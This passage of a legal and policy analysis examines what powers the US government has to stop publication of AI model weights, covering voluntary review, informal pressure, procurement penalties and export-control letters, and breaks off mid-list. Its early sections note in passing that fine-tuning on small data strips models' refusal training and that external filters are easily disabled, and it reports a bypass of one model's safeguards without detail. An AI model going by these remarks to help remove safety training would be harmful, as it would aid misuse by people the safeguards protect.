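# How quickly, and under what law, could the US government stop the publication of AI model weights?

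## What the government would have to stop, and what it needs in order to act

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, may have trillions of them. Anyone with suitable computers can run, copy or modify a model if they have its weights and its architecture, the structure that determines how the weights act on an input. The leading US developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models running on their own servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

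A developer that posts weights online cannot take them back. If the US government believes a model is too dangerous to publish, it must therefore act before the upload or within hours of it, and it needs a law that allows it to act. Older software disputes offer limited guidance on which law. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, that governments considered banning narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software as such. For AI, legislators have already considered licensing and certification schemes that an openly released frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) could not satisfy. California's legislature passed one of them, S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

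### What a download contains

Developers produce weights by running training code over enormous datasets on specialised chips, which is the expensive part of making a model. Anyone who downloads the weights skips that step. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so an outsider could not rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions hardly matter for misuse, because the weights let a user fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

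Fine-tuning is one of the main ways people remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have tried to make that training harder to undo, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse those protections too, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). External filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs offer even less protection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial to disable for a user who has the model. A government evaluator therefore has to assess what a model can do once somebody has removed its refusals, and can give little weight to a developer's promise of better safeguards.

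### How a release happens

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026, promised to release the weights, and posted them late on 27 July. Any government that objected had perhaps ten days' warning. The files went to Hugging Face, the US-owned site where developers typically publish open models. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their total size as 1.56 terabytes. *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, says that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting half an hour before the upload, and that the page had more than 4,000 likes half an hour after it.

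On the first day, Huawei's chip business and cloud companies including Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced that they had adapted their systems to K3. Getting such a large model to run well on new hardware takes preparation, so some of these companies may have had the files, or at least the architecture, before the public did. An order addressed only to the developer might not cover those companies.

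Users download the files from the host and upload them to their own accounts or to other sites, which creates mirrors. Some compress the weights so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Others share them over peer-to-peer protocols such as BitTorrent, in which each downloader passes pieces of the file to others. A developer could also release the weights over such a protocol from the start, without using a hosting site.

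10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed repackagings, about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the repackagings, but copies also exist in other registries such as Ollama, and deleting the original does not remove them.

These figures come mostly from smaller models, though. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters (a parameter here is one weight), a size that runs on a laptop. K3 has 2.8 trillion and needs a powerful multi-GPU server, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. A model of that size will probably spread to fewer people at first, but those people keep their copies.

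### Before and after the upload

Before the upload, one known company holds the weights, and one order can cover all or nearly all copies. Afterwards, the copies belong to people the government cannot list, many of them in countries where its orders have no force. The developer cannot list these people either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that after download there is no central point from which the developer could observe how people use the model or pass it on.

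In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2. The company deleted it a few hours later because the researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it, and they put it back on Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft needed nobody's permission to delete the model, but it still failed to keep it offline.

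A developer can withdraw a closed model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

An order to stop publication would work best before the upload, but that is also when it is hardest to defend legally. The harm is still only a forecast, the evidence may be a test that officials would rather not make public, and American courts distrust orders not to publish more than any other kind.

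### The need for a statute

Danger alone does not give a federal official the power to stop a publication. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. During the Korean War President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel production and ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had refused to authorise such seizures, as the official syllabus to *Youngstown* records. Truman could not rely on his position as Commander in Chief either. Judges today often turn to Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* summarises as three situations: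 presidential power is at its highest where Congress has granted it, uncertain where Congress has been silent (Jackson's "zone of twilight"), and weakest where the President acts against the will of Congress. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, notes that only Black and Justice Douglas insisted on specific authority, while the other justices in the majority took differing views of emergency power. A President with a real emergency and no statute might therefore not be certain to lose, but a statute would make his case much stronger.

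### Five ways to intervene

The government's mildest option is for an official to phone the company and ask it to wait. This can happen within the hour and needs no special power, but the company may refuse.

An order to one company forbids it to do a particular thing. An official signs the order under a statute, and it can be binding as soon as the company receives it. The Commerce Department used this kind of order in June 2026, when it informed the US developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

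A general rule covers everyone who does what it describes, including developers the agency doesn't know about. But issuing one usually takes months, because agencies normally have to publish a proposal and accept comments before a rule takes effect.

To get an injunction, the government sues and asks a judge to order the defendant not to publish. A defendant who disobeys the order can be punished for contempt. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, sometimes within a day, but the government still needs a legal ground for its suit and evidence it is willing to show the court.

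A prosecution punishes someone for breaking a criminal law that was already in force. The prospect of prison may deter a developer from publishing weights, but a conviction two years after publication does not remove the files. In practice the forms of government action overlap, because many statutes make it a crime to disobey an order issued under them, so a letter to one company can carry the threat of prosecution.

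### Three cases

The effect of any of this depends heavily on the facts, and three hypothetical cases cover most of the range. In all three, the government's evaluation is assumed to be sound, although a court would not simply accept that.

In Case A, a US company plans to post a model's weights on Friday. On Tuesday a government evaluation finds that the model gives serious help with biological or cyber attacks, which leaves officials three days to act. The company has offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of US courts. The files are still on its own servers and perhaps those of a few partners.

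Case B has the same timetable and finding, but the developer is a Chinese company with no US office. A US order may have little effect on the company, and the nearest party that must obey US law could be the site where it plans to upload the weights. Kimi K3 came close to this situation. Its weights went up on Hugging Face even though, according to Digital Trends, White House officials had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model and on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not publicly responded to those claims.

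Beijing might stop the release in Case B instead. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, and that the draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models. They also report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. Washington could hardly rely on this, because the proposal is still a draft and might not cover a model whose danger is biological unless Chinese officials considered the model world-leading.

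Case C starts too late to prevent publication, because the weights have been on a US-owned hosting site for six hours and users have copied them thousands of times. That count is realistic. KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025) reports that Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, averaged 16,000 downloads a day in the summer of 2025, or about 4,000 every six hours, and a launch day would probably be busier. Download counts include repeats, so fewer people than that would hold a copy. Six hours is also long enough to finish a download, since files the size of K3's take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection at full speed.

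A takedown in Case C could still limit casual use if it removed the files before others compressed and mirrored them. 10a Labs found that people who build applications mostly use these repackaged copies. The takedown would not affect a capable group that downloaded the original files in the first hour.

### Four questions for every power

An official choosing among the available powers needs the same four answers about each.

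- Who can sign it? Some powers need the President in person, while others belong to a department head or to an official several levels down. With three days to go, every extra signature is a cost.
- How fast does it bind? An order may take effect on receipt, on publication or only after a hearing. The company in Case A needs a binding order by Friday, whereas in Case C each hour adds copies.
- Whom does it reach? The possible targets are the developer, the hosting site, people who already hold copies, and foreigners in any of those roles. A power that is ample for Case A may be useless in Case B.
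- Where is it most likely to fail in court? A judge may find that the statute does not cover weights, that the agency skipped a required procedure, or that the order violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

The First Amendment objection involves the concept of a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before it occurs instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. An order not to upload weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech, but whether they do is unclear, as Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

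The other idea is the level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification a court requires for a law that burdens speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that it has a compelling reason for the law and has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve its aim, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs an important reason and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary, and laws often survive.

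## Asking the developer to wait, and when a request becomes unlawful pressure

If the government phones a developer and asks it to wait, the company might agree because the evidence worries it, and the government may lawfully present that evidence. But if the company agrees because it fears losing federal contracts, the request may have become an unlawful threat.

### The voluntary review

President Trump created a formal channel for such requests when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A draft of the order set a 90-day window, but the White House shortened it after industry representatives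 argued that it would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The review applies only to a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that gives serious help with a biological attack but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify. In Case A, the government's finding could concern either biological attacks or hacking.

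An official cannot use the order as authority to stop a release. Under section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. Section 3(c) doesn't forbid licensing under other laws, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, not this order, for its June letter to Anthropic.

The framework left out open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported on 4 August that the administration expected submissions only from makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt from testing, according to The Straits Times'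 *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

These accounts rest largely on unnamed people who knew about a closed meeting. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. No reversal of the exemption has come to light since, but outsiders would struggle to notice one because they have never seen the framework.

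It is a little strange that the government reviews models a developer could withdraw after release but exempts those the developer couldn't. The administration's reasons seem to be mostly about competition. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory reviews of both kinds of model.

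An official can still phone an open-weight developer, but the framework would not provide agreed terms for sharing the model or the test results. With three days left, the two sides would have to improvise those terms.

### How voluntary the arrangement is

Requests have had some effect on closed developers. In June 2026 OpenAI limited a release to selected partners at the government's request. Ramkumar says the company delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that published weights over the government's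 objection might be embarrassed but would not break any law.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review a de facto licensing system. Ramkumar reports that industry executives have said bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. They had just watched the government use export controls against Anthropic. A company in that position may treat a request as a condition of release even though it is not an order.

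Secrecy makes this worse because a developer can't check whether an official is asking for more than the framework provides. Under an ordinary licensing law, applicants know the criteria and usually have some way to appeal. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers mostly did not get the preview that large companies received.

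The administration responds that it has deliberately avoided licensing. Section 3(c) of the order supports this, and Cairncross argued in August that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He wanted a flexible structure that encouraged companies and government to share information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves. He did so partly because companies complained that the government's reviews were ad hoc.

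I think the administration is right about the form of the arrangement.

A developer can legally refuse a request to wait, but a court would still ask whether officials made the consequences of refusing so severe that the request worked as an order.

### When a request becomes a threat

The Supreme Court dealt with informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission set up to protect young people from objectionable books could not ban a book or prosecute a seller. But it sent distributors lists of titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Court held that this was a system of prior restraint, even though no distributor had received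 a binding order.

In Bantam Books v. Sullivan, the Supreme Court left room for genuine consultation in which officials help a distributor understand and obey a valid law. An official who truthfully explains that a planned upload of model weights needs an export licence is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one who hints at a power the government doesn't have.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their technical infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. It restated the rule that officials may argue forcefully for what they want but may not threaten to use government power against someone in order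 to punish or suppress speech.

To tell persuasion from coercion, courts commonly look at four things, none of which is decisive alone:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

The second factor complicates requests to AI developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Trump's order brings into the design of the framework, is part of the Commerce Department, as is the agency that runs export controls. A developer could therefore take even a polite request from a government scientist as a request from a regulator.

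A developer would still have to show that publishing weights counts as speech. The government could also distinguish *Vullo* by arguing that it is worried about a biological or cyber attack, not about anyone's opinions. That argument has some force, but Rhode Island lost even though it also claimed to be preventing harm.

### Government contracts as the threat

Federal agencies are large customers for AI, so an official can threaten a company without mentioning prosecution. The best evidence of how this works comes from a 2026 dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

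The timetable happened to match Case A. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on Tuesday 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of compelling it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

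Formal designations under two procurement statutes followed in March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Congress assigned challenges under each statute to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. Congress defined the relevant risk as that of "an adversary" sabotaging or otherwise subverting such a system. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that the Pentagon had, as it conceded, skipped required steps. She found nothing in § 3252 that allowed Hegseth to make all defence contractors stop dealing with the company.

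Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. The official who wrote the government's four-page justification complained in it of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but emailed Amodei two days after the document's date to say that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process before penalising it. Her ruling permanently blocked the designation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

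The D.C. Circuit considered the other designation, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The wording explains part of the difference. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what the government buys. According to the passages of the opinion quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to include simply operating or controlling something, so Anthropic's motives did not matter.

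The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

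The D.C. Circuit probably rejected the retaliation claim that Lin accepted partly out of deference to the government, since wording cannot explain the different outcomes. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it stressed its reluctance to manage military purchasing during an active conflict. Judges might defer less in a dispute about publishing weights, which would be less closely connected to combat.

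Both disputes may still be open. The government appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but it is unclear whether it has appealed her August judgment. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The § 4713 designation stands until a court rules otherwise.

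A developer with federal customers therefore has reason to take a hint about its contracts seriously. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic still did not give in by the Friday deadline or afterwards. A procurement penalty can make a company regret publishing, but it doesn't prevent the upload. Such a penalty would also be poorly suited to publication, because posting weights gives a developer no new control over the systems the government buys.

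### What a request could achieve

In Case A, it is worth asking the developer to wait immediately, while other officials prepare something binding. The caller should share as much of the evaluation as possible and ask for something specific, such as a two-week delay. The caller could also ask the company to offer the model through its own servers first and hold back the weights, which would let it keep its launch date. A responsible developer might well accept, since it would not want to be associated with an attack.

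The official who calls the company should not mention contracts or unrelated investigations. If the company agrees and later regrets it, a written record of a polite request with evidence attached would be the government's best defence. If the company refuses, the official has lost perhaps an hour, but the call may also prompt a hostile company to upload the weights early, so a department with a binding order nearly ready might prefer to serve the order first.

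Requests are weak in Case B because the Chinese developer probably has no federal contracts to lose and may care more about what Beijing wants. The voluntary review does not cover its model either. An American official could ask the hosting site to refuse the files, but the developer could then upload them elsewhere.

Asking the host also brings the government closer to the facts of *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, where officials pressured a distributor or an insurer as a way to silence someone else. The same risk arises in Case C, where the host could take the files down within minutes of a call. The host may be willing to do so under its own rules, and a host that decides for itself after seeing the evidence has not been coerced.

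## Ordering a licence by letter: export controls and the June 2026 Anthropic directive

If the developer in Case A refuses to wait, the fastest binding order is probably a letter from the Commerce Department imposing an export licence requirement. In June 2026 one such letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in less than seven hours. But Congress and the department wrote export law mainly for goods and technical know-how sent to known customers, so it does not fully fit an upload that anyone may download.

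### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. It does so under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a licence if the EAR cover the item, the company is exporting it, and a rule requires a licence for that export.

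Commodities, software and technology can all be "subject to the EAR", meaning that the regulations cover them. Broadly, the EAR cover anything in the United States, as well as American items abroad. They exclude published material, which is a difficulty for a government trying to stop publication. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Weights might count as technology because nobody can run the model without them, or as software because a computer runs them.

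The simplest kind of export is sending an item out of the United States by any means, including over the internet. Moving it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it on within a foreign country is an in-country transfer.

The EAR also treat a company's release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the rule affects many engineers at American AI companies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule does not apply to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Sending object code abroad is still an export.

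Many exports need no licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and each entry determines which countries an item can't be exported to without a licence. The Biden administration created an entry for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it. Under Part 744 of the EAR, an unlisted item can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. These rules generally apply only when the exporter knows about a dangerous use.

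ECRA's penalties are in section 4819 of the U.S. Code. After offering a hearing, BIS can fine a violator $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar it from exporting. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Executives' fear of prison would matter more than the civil fine, because twice the value of a free download may be nothing and $300,000 would be little to a company that spends billions on training.

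The rules also forbid anyone to store or transfer an item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A hosting site that knew the developer needed a licence and accepted the files anyway would therefore be taking a legal risk itself.

### What BIS can put in a letter

Companies usually have to work out for themselves whether they need a licence. In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that a particular export now needs one. The company can no longer say it did not know of the risk, and BIS does not have to publish anything. ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to maintain a process for informing people individually that they need a licence (50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(15)).

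BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters covered particular customers that might be involved in making weapons of mass destruction, and BIS often followed up with a broader public rule. A letter about published weights could not name a particular customer.

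The rest of the legal basis depends on the danger. For biological weapons, BIS can use section 744.4 of the EAR, which covers items that might contribute to chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. ECRA also allows the Secretary to inform any US person that they need a licence for activities that "may support" the design, development, production or use of such weapons. The Secretary must refuse the licence if the activity would make a material contribution to them. Publishing a model that gives serious help with a biological attack arguably fits the words "may support". A court might still ask whose weapon the developer was supporting, since the government would have no particular weapons programme in mind.

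Commerce cannot use these provisions against a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking. In June it turned instead to section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. BIS introduced controls of this kind in January 2021, after Congress had extended ECRA to activities connected with foreign military intelligence services (BIS, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, 2021). Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for particular exports if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user.

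The section covers ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and defines "end user" and "end use" more narrowly than the terms suggest. An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. An end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military equipment to support such an organisation, or building the exported item into that equipment. Either one is enough for BIS to require a licence. For example, BIS could require one for a model that finds flaws in a power company's software because of the risk that the GRU would obtain it, even if no military equipment is involved.

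Another ECRA provision, section 4817, seems better suited to AI. It sets up a process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1), in the text published by FindLaw, requires the Secretary to control them and permits interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". This appears to let the Secretary send an is-informed letter about these technologies without finding that a weapons programme or a spy agency is involved.

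But subsection (b)(1) applies to technology that agencies have already identified, and the process for identifying it must include a notice and comment period. ECRA exempts BIS from much of the general law on public comment, but this requirement is in ECRA itself. An interim control would still be useful after agencies had identified a technology, while they were writing a full regulation. This weakens a possible government argument that an interim control makes sense only if it comes before the notice and comment period.

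### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. It had held Mythos back from wide release because of the model's hacking ability. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

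Someone then found a way past the safeguards. It was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

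At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," he wrote, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered any export, reexport or transfer of Mythos or Fable to any country or any foreign person. Lutnick cited section 744.22 and section 4817(b)(1), and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section 4817 power.

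The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute.

Talks started immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section 4817 process and what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk. Their letter, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asks whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

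Lutnick relaxed the order in two further letters. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

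Over 18 days, the government obtained commitments about models that Anthropic had not yet released, and it never had to defend the order before a judge.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's weights stayed throughout on servers it controlled. Customers sent prompts over the internet and got answers back. Much of the legal criticism of the directive therefore concerned whether those customers had received an export.

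The Harvard Law Review essay argues that they probably had not. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either. Mayer Brown adds that in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, as long as the provider handed over no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the agency's website in June. In January the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access.

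The government would probably cite distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation does leak some of the technology. But programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review uses this comparison to argue that the possibility of distillation alone should not make access to a model count as a release.

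A more promising theory treats the answers themselves as the export. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the EAR already control, such as cyberattack software. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* offers some evidence that models produce such answers. It reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers, and each produced information that the separate export rules for weapons would probably restrict. The testers asked ordinary questions and did not try to defeat the models' safeguards, but they did not verify the answers by building anything.

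This would justify stopping particular answers from reaching particular people. To justify a complete ban on foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention individual outputs. The critics have the better argument here, mainly because BIS had told companies the opposite for over a decade.

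One lawsuit could have settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The shutdown had cut off its development team in Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that Fable and its outputs were informational materials. ECRA generally bars BIS from controlling such materials if the President could not control them under his emergency economic powers. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement.

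Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported for Law360 on 7 July. No judge had ruled on any of Legion's arguments, so the case sets no precedent for or against a similar letter about weights.

### Why weights fit better

Someone who downloads weights gets the technology itself. Rozenshtein therefore calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review, despite its doubts about hosted access, accepts that access to weights is probably a release. The government would not need to argue that users obtain the technology through distillation or individual answers.

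Whether weights are more like source code or object code would not matter much either. That distinction affects deemed exports inside the United States, but a public upload also sends copies abroad.

The developer probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that it only uploads files to a server in Virginia and that foreign users do the exporting when they download them. ECRA makes it unlawful to attempt or cause a violation, and a company that offers a file to the whole internet knows that some downloads will come from abroad. The company also couldn't limit an open page to Americans, because it couldn't check who was downloading the weights. As with Fable, a rule that formally covers foreigners would stop the release for everyone.

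The country problem remains if the danger is hacking. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide licence requirement based on section 744.22 as unprecedented, since the section concerns military intelligence in named countries. The government has a better answer for weights than it had in June, because a public upload reaches every country, including China and Russia, and nobody can then keep a copy from the GRU. The provider of a hosted model can at least try to block users in those countries.

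A judge might still reject this answer because almost any useful technical file on the open internet could reach a Russian intelligence officer. If that possibility were enough, the list of countries would hardly limit BIS. The government could reply that the section requires an unacceptable risk, and that few files would help the GRU as much as this model.

If the evaluation in Case A found a biological danger, the government would have a stronger legal case, because neither section 744.4 nor the related power in ECRA has a country list that it would need to read broadly. Officials should therefore not copy the June letter in that situation.

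Section 4817 also has no country list, and could support a letter about either kind of danger. It would be useful as a second authority, but a letter that relied on it alone would fail if a court held that the agencies had to identify the technology first.

### The letter in Case A

Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person's access to the models. For Case A a narrower letter would do, because the government's aim is to stop publication. It could contain the following:

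1. The item. BIS names the model and covers its weights in any format, including compressed and fine-tuned versions, so that the company cannot publish a slightly altered copy.
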